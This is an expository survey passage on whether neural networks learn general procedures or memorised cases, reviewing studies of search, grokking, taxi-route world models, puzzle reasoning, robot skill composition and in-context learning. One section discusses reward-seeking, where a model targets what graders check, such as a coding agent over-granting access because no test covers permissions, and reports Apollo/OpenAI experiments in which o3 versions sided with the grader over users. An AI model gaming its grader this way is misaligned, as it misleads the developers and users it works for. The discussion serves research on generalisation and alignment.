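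Reinforcement learning has a related weakness, because it can reward only what a model already does at least sometimes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied games in which a familiar action, such as using a key, usually works, but the evidence sometimes favours switching to another, such as using a hammer. On new problems, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. When the switch was rare, however, training cut the original model's already small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

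Suppose a model tries a useful strategy in one out of 10,000 suitable attempts. If training includes 1,000 such attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the model never tries the strategy during training. Developers can add demonstrations of it, but they have to know which strategy the model needs.

### General search without trying every plan

The previous section described a search through 40-bit programs that would take almost 13 days. If general search always worked like that, training would seldom produce it. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that efficient search rarely checks complete plans one by one.

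Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. His example is a grocery trip. Someone with a full calendar looks for a free time first, because few times will work. There are a dozen shops, so the choice of shop can wait. Frozen food has to go home immediately, which points to a time near the end of the day. Each step rules out many plans without examining them. With 40 possible times, 12 shops and five routes, there would be 2,400 complete plans, but someone who chose the time, then the shop and then the route would consider only 57 options. This could miss the best combination, but it usually finds a good one.

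To search this way, a planner needs *heuristics*, rules of thumb about where to look. These are usually specific to one kind of problem, but Wentworth argues that a planner need not learn them separately for each kind, because general methods can generate them. The best understood of these methods, on his account, is *relaxation*. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution to guide its search on the full problem.

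In a maze, for example, the planner can roughly estimate the remaining distance by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line to the exit. The standard algorithm A* adds this estimate to the distance already travelled on each partial route, then extends the route with the lowest total. A route that has covered 30 metres and ended 40 metres from the exit scores 70, so A* extends it before one that has covered 20 metres and ended 80 metres away, which scores 100. Walls can only make a route longer, so once A* has found a complete route of 90 metres, it can discard every partial route that scores more than 90.

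A coding agent could use relaxation too. Suppose an engineer asks it to move 20 services to Contoso Identity. The agent might first order the services only by when their old certificates expire, and then add the other constraints, such as which services must change together.

Wentworth gives two further reasons why one search process could serve many goals. First, heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. A person short of time will start with the calendar whether planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. Second, search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may include a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which the same process can find when given a different destination. A network that can reuse one process does not need to store a separate planner for every part of a problem.

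In a comment on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang pointed out that a planner already has to understand a problem well to know which constraints to relax. Lang also thought that something still has to try options at the lowest level, as a computer does when it checks a list of shops. Wentworth replied that trying options is fine once the planner has reduced a big problem to small ones, and that most of the work is in reducing it. This reply addresses Lang's second point better than the first. An agent that does not know that Contoso Identity refuses connections between different environments may relax the wrong constraint and produce an unworkable plan.

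Wentworth's definition also leaves out gathering information, building models and carrying out plans. Working with an unfamiliar library requires all three, so a network could learn general-purpose search and still be poor at investigating.

### Pressure from new problems

In another comment on the post, Thane Ruthenis argued that agents in the real world often face problems for which they could not have memorised even a nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to become general. Wentworth said this reason had been missing and was very important. Ruthenis thought the pressure would be greater if selection favoured agents that could thrive in entirely new environments, and suspected that human intelligence developed this way. Developers create a milder form of the same pressure when they avoid repeating training examples.

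The strength of this pressure depends on what is new about each example. If every training task involved a new library with its own documentation and faults, memorising function names would not help an agent, but reading the documentation and running tests would. If the tasks were instead a thousand login forms that differed only in colour and wording, the agent could complete them all with one fixed routine.

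### Whether training favours compact solutions

Wentworth and Hubinger et al. also argue that training tends to produce compact policies. For a long, complicated maze, a list of every turn takes more space than a general algorithm for solving mazes. A training process that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one.

Wentworth argues that training would favour compact policies because more settings of the weights produce them. Suppose a network has six weights with ten possible values each. If a policy depends on particular values of only three weights, the other three can take any value, so 1,000 settings produce that policy. Only ten settings produce a policy that depends on five. Other things being equal, training is more likely to arrive at the policy with more settings.

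Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued in a post that training does not select for inner search, disputed this in the comments on Wentworth's post. He argued that large networks generalise because of *weight decay*, a common training technique that pushes weights towards zero. Weight decay favours a small sum of squared weights, which is different from a short description. A network with a single nonzero weight of 10 has a sum of 100. One with 100 different weights between 0 and 0.5 has a sum of at most 25, but takes far more numbers to describe.

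Vendrov also thought that if most of a large model's weights were free to vary, developers should be able to compress a model such as GPT-3 to between a tenth and a hundredth of its size. In practice, he said, they could compress models only to about half their size before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that half would already be a lot of freedom, and that the freedom might also lie in combinations of many weights, so developers could not simply delete individual ones. He described work suggesting that networks with fewer and smaller independent features have more good settings around them, which would tie small weights more closely to simplicity. Vendrov agreed that showing the two were roughly equivalent would settle an important point for him.

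Later research partly supports Wentworth. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that, in an idealised form of learning, a quantity called the local learning coefficient governs which policies are most probable. Roughly, the coefficient is low when many nearby settings of the weights perform about equally well, so it measures something close to the freedom in Wentworth's argument. The theory predicts that training will move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the best achievable reward. In a small grid world, regret did fall in sharp steps while the coefficient rose.

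This result implies that training produces more complex policies when the added complexity earns enough reward. It does not imply that simple policies are general, since a shortcut can be simple too. If a search procedure is complex, training may produce a series of cruder habits first.

The learned-procedure view does not depend entirely on compactness. Vendrov still thought the compactness argument was wrong, but conceded that methods such as relaxation are a strong reason to expect networks to learn something like A*, despite the extra computation. He thought the recursive nature of search was a further reason to expect this only in recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in, and not in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. But an agent that writes out its reasoning and reads it back has a similar loop, even if its network is a transformer.

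### Broad ability from heuristics alone

A network might also become broadly capable without any general search. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI risk, gives the example of a language model that is told "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. The essay suggests that the model has a stored module for arithmetic, with empty slots for names and values, and that more abstract modules select and fill in simpler ones, up to "do mathematical reasoning". Such a system could handle a wide range of problems, because a thousand modules can form a billion sequences of three.

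According to the essay, a model of this kind can adapt only in ways its training prepared it for, and cannot develop new modules while it works. The essay defines general intelligence as the ability to generate new heuristics in any environment, which a system either has or lacks, and predicts that larger language models will not acquire it.

This account does not easily explain some behaviour of recent agents, such as the successful experiments in ExplorationBench and the way Claude Opus 4.6 generates Brainfuck code. A defender of the essay could reply that "propose a rule and test it" is just another stored module. But a module that can investigate unfamiliar systems is a learned procedure, so the defender would be conceding much of the learned-procedure view. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how far from its training such a module still works.

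Good performance on ordinary tasks cannot settle whether training has produced general reasoning. According to the essay, general intelligence below a superhuman level is very difficult to verify from the outside. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal workings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do so. Researchers therefore need tests on new kinds of task and studies that look for planning inside networks. Heuristics alone must also fail on tasks without patterns, such as the hash-function game.

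There may be no sharp boundary between using stored responses and searching. A network could rely on stored responses for familiar tasks and search more as those responses fit less well.

### General strategies that developers do not want

Varied training may also favour general strategies that developers don't want. One is *reward-seeking*, in which a model thinks about what will earn a high score instead of what the user wants. A coding agent might learn to predict what the tests will check. This helps with almost every programming task in training, but with Contoso Identity, it could lead the agent to grant a service far too much access because no test covers permissions.

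*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each hour of practice in an environment adds one point to a local skill, which helps only in that environment, and 0.2 points to a general strategy, which helps in all of them. Developers divide 1,000 hours equally among the environments. With two environments, each local skill reaches 500 points and the general strategy reaches 200. With ten, each local skill reaches only 100 points, while the general strategy still reaches 200.

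*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, adds that a strategy's initial frequency matters. A model that rarely seeks reward at first can still come to do so habitually, but this takes a greater variety of environments. The result assumes that reward-seeking initially earns more on average than other approaches, and that skill at it transfers to new environments at least as well as other skills do. One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on the local skill in each environment, in which case training could simply improve that skill. The post warns against taking the toy model's details too seriously.

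Evidence on whether reward-seeking emerges is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a single model, so it does not overturn the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce this effect. Both experiments compared stages of training rather than levels of variety, so neither tests the framework's prediction directly.

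Useful skills also carry over between environments, and another reader of *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example. Variety helps any strategy that works widely, whether or not developers want it, so they also need training tasks on which the wanted and unwanted strategies earn different rewards. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and varying the layouts will not distinguish the two while every door is red. To do that, developers need mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

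## Whether networks learn the rule or the cases

Both the coverage view and the learned-procedure view depend on networks learning something more general than their training examples. Tests of commercial models give weak evidence on whether they do, because outsiders seldom know what those models trained on. In a controlled study, researchers create the training data themselves, so they know which tasks are new to the network.

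### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model only on this puzzle. A conventional algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and each solution became a line of training text containing the starting board, the moves and a mark for "solved". The model learned to predict the next symbol in these lines.

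The trained model solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it made exactly the same moves as the algorithm. It can't have memorised these solutions, because there are over ten trillion possible boards and training included about one in ten million of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a stuck tile. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the final mark. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

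Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained no starting board that close. Every training solution did pass through nearly solved boards at the end, so the model was trained on the last move a million times, but always after a long series of other moves. It learned something far more general than a list of cases but narrower than the rules of the puzzle.

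A developer could probably fix this by adding easy boards to the training set. But they would first have to discover the problem, and a test on 3,000 random boards would almost certainly miss it.

### Recombining commands and facts

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks on SCAN, a set of artificial commands, such as "walk twice", that each stand for a sequence of actions. Networks did almost perfectly when the test commands were a random sample of the whole set. But when the training commands used other verbs in many combinations and "jump" only on its own, the networks nearly always failed on commands such as "jump twice". They also did poorly on commands that needed more actions than any in training. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts *compositional generalisation*.

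Lake and Baroni got much better results in 2023 by changing the training. Each practice task came with a few examples of made-up words. The words' meanings changed from one task to the next, so the network had to work them out from the examples instead of memorising them. It learned to recombine words about as systematically as people do, although it still failed on longer sequences. This supports the learned-procedure view, but only for the kind of recombination the network had practised.

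A network may also be able to combine facts in some ways but not others. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on 40,000 facts, 20 about each of 2,000 invented entities. For 95% of the facts, training also included some conclusions that followed from two of them. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The other 5% of the facts appeared only on their own.

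The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, it had got at most 9.2% of the held-out conclusions from the larger group right. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right, a late improvement that researchers call *grokking*. It never learned to combine the facts that had appeared only by themselves, even after two million steps.

The researchers traced this failure to the order in which the network's layers work. The lower layers looked up the first fact (the wife is Michelle), and the upper layers looked up the second (Michelle was born in 1964). The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of any fact that could come second, but training led them to store only facts that had come second in a training example. The network did better at comparisons, such as which of two people is older. It could compare even entities whose facts had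 appeared in training only separately, because the same lower layers could look up both values at once.

These experiments also bear on the argument that training favours compact solutions. In one setting, memorising everything would have required storing about 314,000 facts and conclusions, while the two-step method needs at most 80,000 stored facts. The network moved from memorising to the two-step method during training, and did so sooner when there were more conclusions per fact or when weight decay was stronger.

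However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that grokking and this kind of internal circuit do not always occur together. Networks that had not yet grokked already followed the same reasoning path on familiar data. Late improvement is therefore weak evidence that a network can reason about new facts.

The network that Wang, Yue and colleagues studied also had to answer in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps. A language model that first writes "Barack's wife is Michelle" can read that sentence back and use its lower layers again to look up Michelle's birth year. This obstacle may therefore matter less for models that reason in writing.

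### Detours on a learned map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random walks, which wander on the way to the destination. Both gave valid directions for 99% of new trips, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

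The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

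The shortest-route training examples averaged about 40 symbols. On trips of that length, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour in about a third of trips. Since the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, the model probably failed on almost every trip that included a detour. Shortest routes, like recordings of good drivers, give a model little practice in getting back on course.

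The random-walk model was also larger and had about 30 times as many training examples, so it had advantages besides variety. But its size can't explain the whole difference, because an equally large model trained on slightly varied shortest routes gave valid directions for only 3% of trips when the chance of a detour was 10%.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was very far from having learned the street map. The map they reconstructed from its routes included physically impossible streets. But in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's internal activity and found that it had an accurate map and used it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity at least 90% of the time. When they changed the activity to represent a different intersection, the model usually made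 the right move for that intersection.

The errors occurred because the model lost track of the taxi's position on the map. Destinations in the test were typically 32 moves away, compared with nine in training. Cases where a ride had lasted at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 5.4% of the test but only 0.1% of training. The model's internal signal for the current position became much weaker in these cases, and it sometimes confused one intersection with another. Artificially strengthening the signal raised the share of rides that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%.

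The shortest-route model had a much poorer map. The same method of reading its position reached 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections. Variety in training therefore seems to affect whether a network learns the map at all, while rare situations can disrupt its use of a map it has learned. Failed routes alone do not show which problem a network has.

### Written reasoning on altered tasks

Language models can often solve harder problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still works when tasks differ from those in training. Their models learned to transform short strings of letters. One operation shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem required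 two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the steps.

The models solved every problem whose pair of operations had appeared in training. In one test, training included three of the four possible pairs, and accuracy on the missing pair was 0.01%. When training left out one of the operations altogether, accuracy was zero.

The models' written steps did not always match their answers. On the missing pair, they wrote the right steps and then gave the wrong answer. In another test, they trained on the two operations in one order and then had to apply them in the opposite order. They wrote the wrong steps but still gave the right answer, because the order does not affect the result. Their chain of thought was at least partly an imitation of familiar text.

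This test is too narrow to support Zhao and colleagues' description of such reasoning outside the training distribution as "a brittle mirage". With only three pairs to learn, a network can fit the training data by learning a separate procedure for each pair, so training does little to make it learn each operation individually. Abedsoltan and colleagues' network, which trained on a much larger family of tasks, handled a missing pair of values well. The failure in the three-pair test was also easy to repair, since adding examples of the missing kind, at about 0.015% of the data, was generally enough for a model to learn it quickly.

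### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

A similar dispute concerned commercial models and longer problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles. They did not know what the models had trained on, but they could make each puzzle larger without changing its basic rules.

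One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all puzzles with five disks, which need 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger puzzles. Near that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the complete solution method did not help.

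In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, although the solution takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the tests had exaggerated the failures. At about ten tokens per move, listing every move in the Tower of Hanoi would exceed the 64,000-token limit for more than about 12 disks. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people, but the researchers had counted these cases as failures. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, Claude Opus 4, o3 and two other models did this with very high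 accuracy, although he ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that most failures began at much smaller sizes. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, far below the token limit. They did not allow programs as answers because code for these puzzles is probably in the training data, so a correct program would be weak evidence of reasoning.

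The error rate per move seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle, so small errors adding up at a constant rate would not explain the results. If each move had a 1% chance of being wrong, a model would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles and only 8% of eight-disk puzzles, without reasoning any worse on the larger ones. But failures on eight disks typically came around move 40, which implies an error rate of about 2.5%. At that rate, a model would solve fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them.

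One likely reason is that models lose track of the disks. In tests with seven disks, *BeyondBench* (2025) found that reasoning models set up the problem correctly and carried out many steps, then made errors because they could not keep a consistent record of the puzzle's state. The taxi model had similar trouble keeping track of its position.

Lawsen's objections about the limit and the impossible puzzles were right, but they don't explain the earlier failures. His programming test is more relevant to current agents, which routinely write and run code, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the Brainfuck tests. An agent that works this way doesn't have to keep track of thousands of moves itself, but on an unfamiliar puzzle it still has to work out which program to write.

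Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, used versions of the same four puzzles in a controlled study. They trained small models on solutions to puzzles of sizes one to seven and tested them on sizes eight to ten. On Block World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks, the best model solved 97% of new puzzles of the sizes it was trained on and 81% of larger ones.

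No model solved a River Crossing puzzle of any size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the best model solved one of the nine test puzzles that were the same sizes as those in training, and that puzzle needed only one move. It solved none of the larger puzzles. There were only 42 Hanoi puzzles at the smaller sizes, so this is weak evidence about whether networks can learn the rule.

Mannem and colleagues attribute the success on Block World to two features of the puzzle: a player can tell whether a move is legal by looking at the top of a stack, and solution length grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. In River Crossing, a player must check everyone present for each move. Longer solutions were therefore manageable when each step depended on little information.

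### Robots that have the skills but select the wrong ones

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, studied a simulated robot that had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which gives 64 possible tasks. When the robot trained on four tasks that together included every object, container and button, it succeeded on less than 1% of the others. It succeeded on 24% after training on eight tasks and 82% after training on 16. The total number of demonstrations was the same each time.

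A robot was more likely to succeed on a new task if it had already trained on more of the task's pairs, such as a particular object with a particular button. The researchers therefore chose 16 training tasks that included every possible pair exactly once. One way to do this is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3, then match each of the 16 object-container pairs with the button whose number is the sum of theirs, minus 4 if the sum is above 3. The robot succeeded on 78.2% of the remaining tasks, almost the same as its overall rate of 78.6% when it trained on all 64.

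To find out why the four-task robot failed, the researchers gave it one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Its success rate on the tasks missing from its original training rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. A robot that trained on the same total amount of data from the start did much worse. The first robot had apparently learned how to grasp, place and press, but not which of these skills a new instruction required. Because the extra demonstrations included the tasks in the test, the 54.7% measures how quickly the robot learned those tasks, not how well it handled new combinations.

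A designed structure could help with this problem. When the researchers added a component that showed the robot only the instruction for its current step, it did well on new combinations even after training on few tasks. In another task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instructions named only the second container. The robot had to look ahead to place the first object correctly, and the added component hid the later step, so a robot that saw the full instruction made fewer errors. Supporters of the built-in view can cite the first result, but the second shows that a designed procedure can fail when its assumptions do not fit the task.

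In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a more extreme failure of selection in a language model. They put either label A or label B in front of the same multiple-choice questions and taught a small model to imitate two invented characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The model imitated each about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label.

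The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions with label A. Accuracy on the same questions rose to 63% under label A and fell to zero under label B. The model still had the knowledge to answer them, but training had made it always act as Alice. In another version, the labels were years, and training on 2025 and then on 2026 raised accuracy for each of those years but left it at zero for 2027.

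Barzdukas and colleagues describe their construction as artificial because they had taught the model to refuse. It shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are, and it offers a repeatable way to test methods for detecting them. A developer who tested this model only under label A would see an improvement and miss the failure under label B.

### Combinations, length and new rules

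New combinations are the easiest kind of novelty in these studies, provided that training is varied enough. SCAN networks failed when one verb had never appeared in a combination, whereas the robot succeeded once it had seen each pair of parts together. Seeing every pair takes more examples than seeing each part a few times, which is all a learner needs in the counting argument about combinations. But it takes far fewer than seeing every combination, at least when the parts interact mainly in pairs.

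Longer tasks are harder because the agent has to keep track of more. They also take it into situations that shorter tasks rarely reach, as the taxi rides did. External tools can help a lot with keeping track, because a program can store the position of every disk without error.

Models scored worst on new rules, but some of these tests were impossible to pass. Zhao and colleagues' models had no way to know what an operation did if it had never appeared in training. A person would also fail without a definition or some examples. A fair test of reasoning about new rules must let the agent learn them from instructions, examples or experiments.

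### Whether small models predict large ones

Making a network larger without changing its training data did little to remove these failures. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that larger networks learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern of successes and failures. Zhao and colleagues found similar weaknesses in models with between 62,000 and 14 billion parameters. Barzdukas and colleagues reproduced their basic result in a model with 27 billion parameters. In the taxi study by Beckmann and colleagues, a smaller random-walk model made fewer navigation errors than the large one.

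But commercial models are larger than these networks and train on far more varied data, and many can write out their reasoning and use tools. A narrow training set makes it easy to find out what a network has not learned, but it also leaves out many examples from which a large model could learn the same skill. The strongest agents' success with Brainfuck would have been hard to predict from a small model trained on three pairs of letter operations.

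Some weaknesses appear in both small and large models. Vafa and colleagues also gave GPT-4 puzzles about where three people were sitting. It solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current models may make such errors at a different rate. Small models are more useful for finding the conditions that cause failures, such as missing pairs and rarely visited states, than for estimating how often a current agent will fail.

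## Whether training on many tasks carries over to new kinds of task

The budget model gave the learned-procedure view some theoretical support. Researchers can test the view by varying the number or variety of training tasks and then giving the network tasks that were not in its training.

### From memorising tasks to learning them

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they chose a random way to mix the pixels of every picture and shuffled the ten labels, so a 3 might be labelled 7. A transformer received labelled pictures from one task, one after another, and had to label the next. On a new task, it could succeed only by learning in context from the earlier pictures.

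With few training tasks, the network memorised them and gained nothing from seeing more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which training task it was facing, which didn't help on new ones. It began to learn new tasks from examples only when it was large enough and had at least 8,192 training tasks. After 99 examples, it correctly labelled 74% of pictures in new digit tasks and 62% in tasks made from pictures of clothing, which it had not trained on. Guessing would give 10%. On small colour photographs it reached only 19%, though standard training on the same 99 examples reached only 15%.

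Nobody wrote this learning method into the network, so the result supports the learned-procedure view. But designers could also build in some of the same ability. A rival system, designed to be unaffected by the order of the inputs and labels, did as well or better on all six collections in the comparison, including a score of 68% on clothing.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task had eight hidden weights. The network saw up to 16 examples, each containing eight numbers and their weighted sum plus random noise, and predicted the sum for each new set of numbers. They trained the network on a fixed set of tasks, with fresh examples each time.

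If the hidden weights always come from the training set, the best strategy is to compare the examples with every stored task and favour the tasks that fit. If any weights can occur, the best strategy is *ridge regression*, a standard formula that fits the weights to the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero. Suppose that tasks have one weight instead of eight, that training included only the weights 1 and 3, and that a new task has a weight of 5, so an input of 1 gives an answer of 5. The stored-task strategy settles on 3, the nearest stored weight, however many examples it receives. At the noise level in the study, ridge regression estimates 4 after one such example and about 4.9 after ten.

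Every training task came from the fixed set, so training rewarded the stored-task strategy. Yet the network switched to ridge regression once the set passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the network better at new tasks when the set was above this threshold, but worse when it was just below.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially. Practically every new task was absent from training, so anyone judging by the number of unseen tasks would have predicted failure. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so up to a point, a larger model may need more variety before it stops relying on stored tasks.

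However, all of these tasks were weighted sums. The network learned to handle any task in that one family, which is a much weaker ability than handling a new kind of task.

### How the training tasks differ from one another

The number of tasks is a poor measure of their variety. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) defined each task by ten weights, which they treated as a direction in space. They trained networks only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well within the training range and worse outside it. When it was larger, they did about equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the fixed direction. Adding more tasks from a narrow range did not have this effect.

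That is a wide range to train on. Directions within 120 degrees make up 75% of all directions in three dimensions, where the threshold was about the same, and about 94% in ten. The networks therefore generalized from most of the possible directions to the remaining ones.

Goddard and colleagues also point to changes that made transformers fail in other researchers' tests, including inputs from a different distribution, tasks at right angles to all the training tasks, and a new form of relationship between inputs and answers. The last of these comes closest to a new kind of task, and transformers largely failed at it even after varied training. However, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows, both in a simplified theory and in experiments with GPT-2, that the right variety of training tasks can let a model succeed on tasks that had zero probability in training.

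Training on a wider variety of tasks can also hurt performance. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on the regression problem. Adding training tasks lowered the error when the test tasks varied in the same ways as the training tasks, but could raise it when the match was poor.

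*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes how, for a given number of training tasks, a model that has learned to generalise switches to memorising those tasks if it is trained for long enough. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain this by the order in which a learner picks up statistics. The learner first predicts from the average training task. Next it learns how inputs and answers vary together in the examples, which works for any task in the family. Later it learns the finer details that distinguish its particular training tasks, and then it starts to memorise.

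If they are right, a small training set can be enough when its simple statistics match those of the whole family. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four training tasks, each defined by three weights. They placed the tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so that they averaged zero and varied equally in every direction. A simple learner then generalised almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion examples. In another test, transformers trained on 256 tasks normally drifted towards memorising, but they kept generalising throughout training when the researchers chose tasks without one of the finer statistical irregularities.

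It is still unknown whether enough variety prevents memorising permanently. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises a critical level of variety above which memorising never sets in, whereas Turnbull and Simon expect it to set in eventually if training is unlimited. Nobody knows how to calculate such statistics for software libraries. Developers can still be fairly confident that how practice libraries differ matters at least as much as how many there are.

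### Worked examples or reward

Language models start a new task with a lot of knowledge, so researchers usually test what a later stage of training adds. The main choices for that stage are reinforcement learning and *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates worked solutions.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by changing the rules after training. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model was trained to answer with compass directions and tested on answering with "left" and "right". In both tests, the instructions stated the new rule. The card figures below are shares of games solved, and the navigation figures are shares of individual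 steps the model got right.

| Test under the new rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, in pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, in pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Most of the difference comes from the damage that supervised fine-tuning did. A score of 1.3% is about what one would expect from a model that kept giving compass directions regardless of the instructions. Reinforcement learning brought only modest gains under the new card rule. It also needed some supervised training first, to make the model's output consistent enough to grade.

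The comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised training may also have been unequal. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning typically gives a model several attempts at each problem, while supervised training supplies one solution. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per problem, raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem did worse. It scored nearly as well as reinforcement learning when given the same number of correct solutions, about 39,000. When they also added about 98,000 failed attempts, it scored equally well, perhaps because many failed attempts contain sound steps.

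Hou and colleagues attribute part of the gain to rare solution methods. Another language model labelled the methods in the solutions and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger training sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used rare methods more often and more successfully on subjects outside mathematics. Covering more of the long tail of methods therefore helped with unfamiliar problems. This is good evidence for the coverage view, except that the training data needs to cover ways of solving problems rather than the problems themselves.

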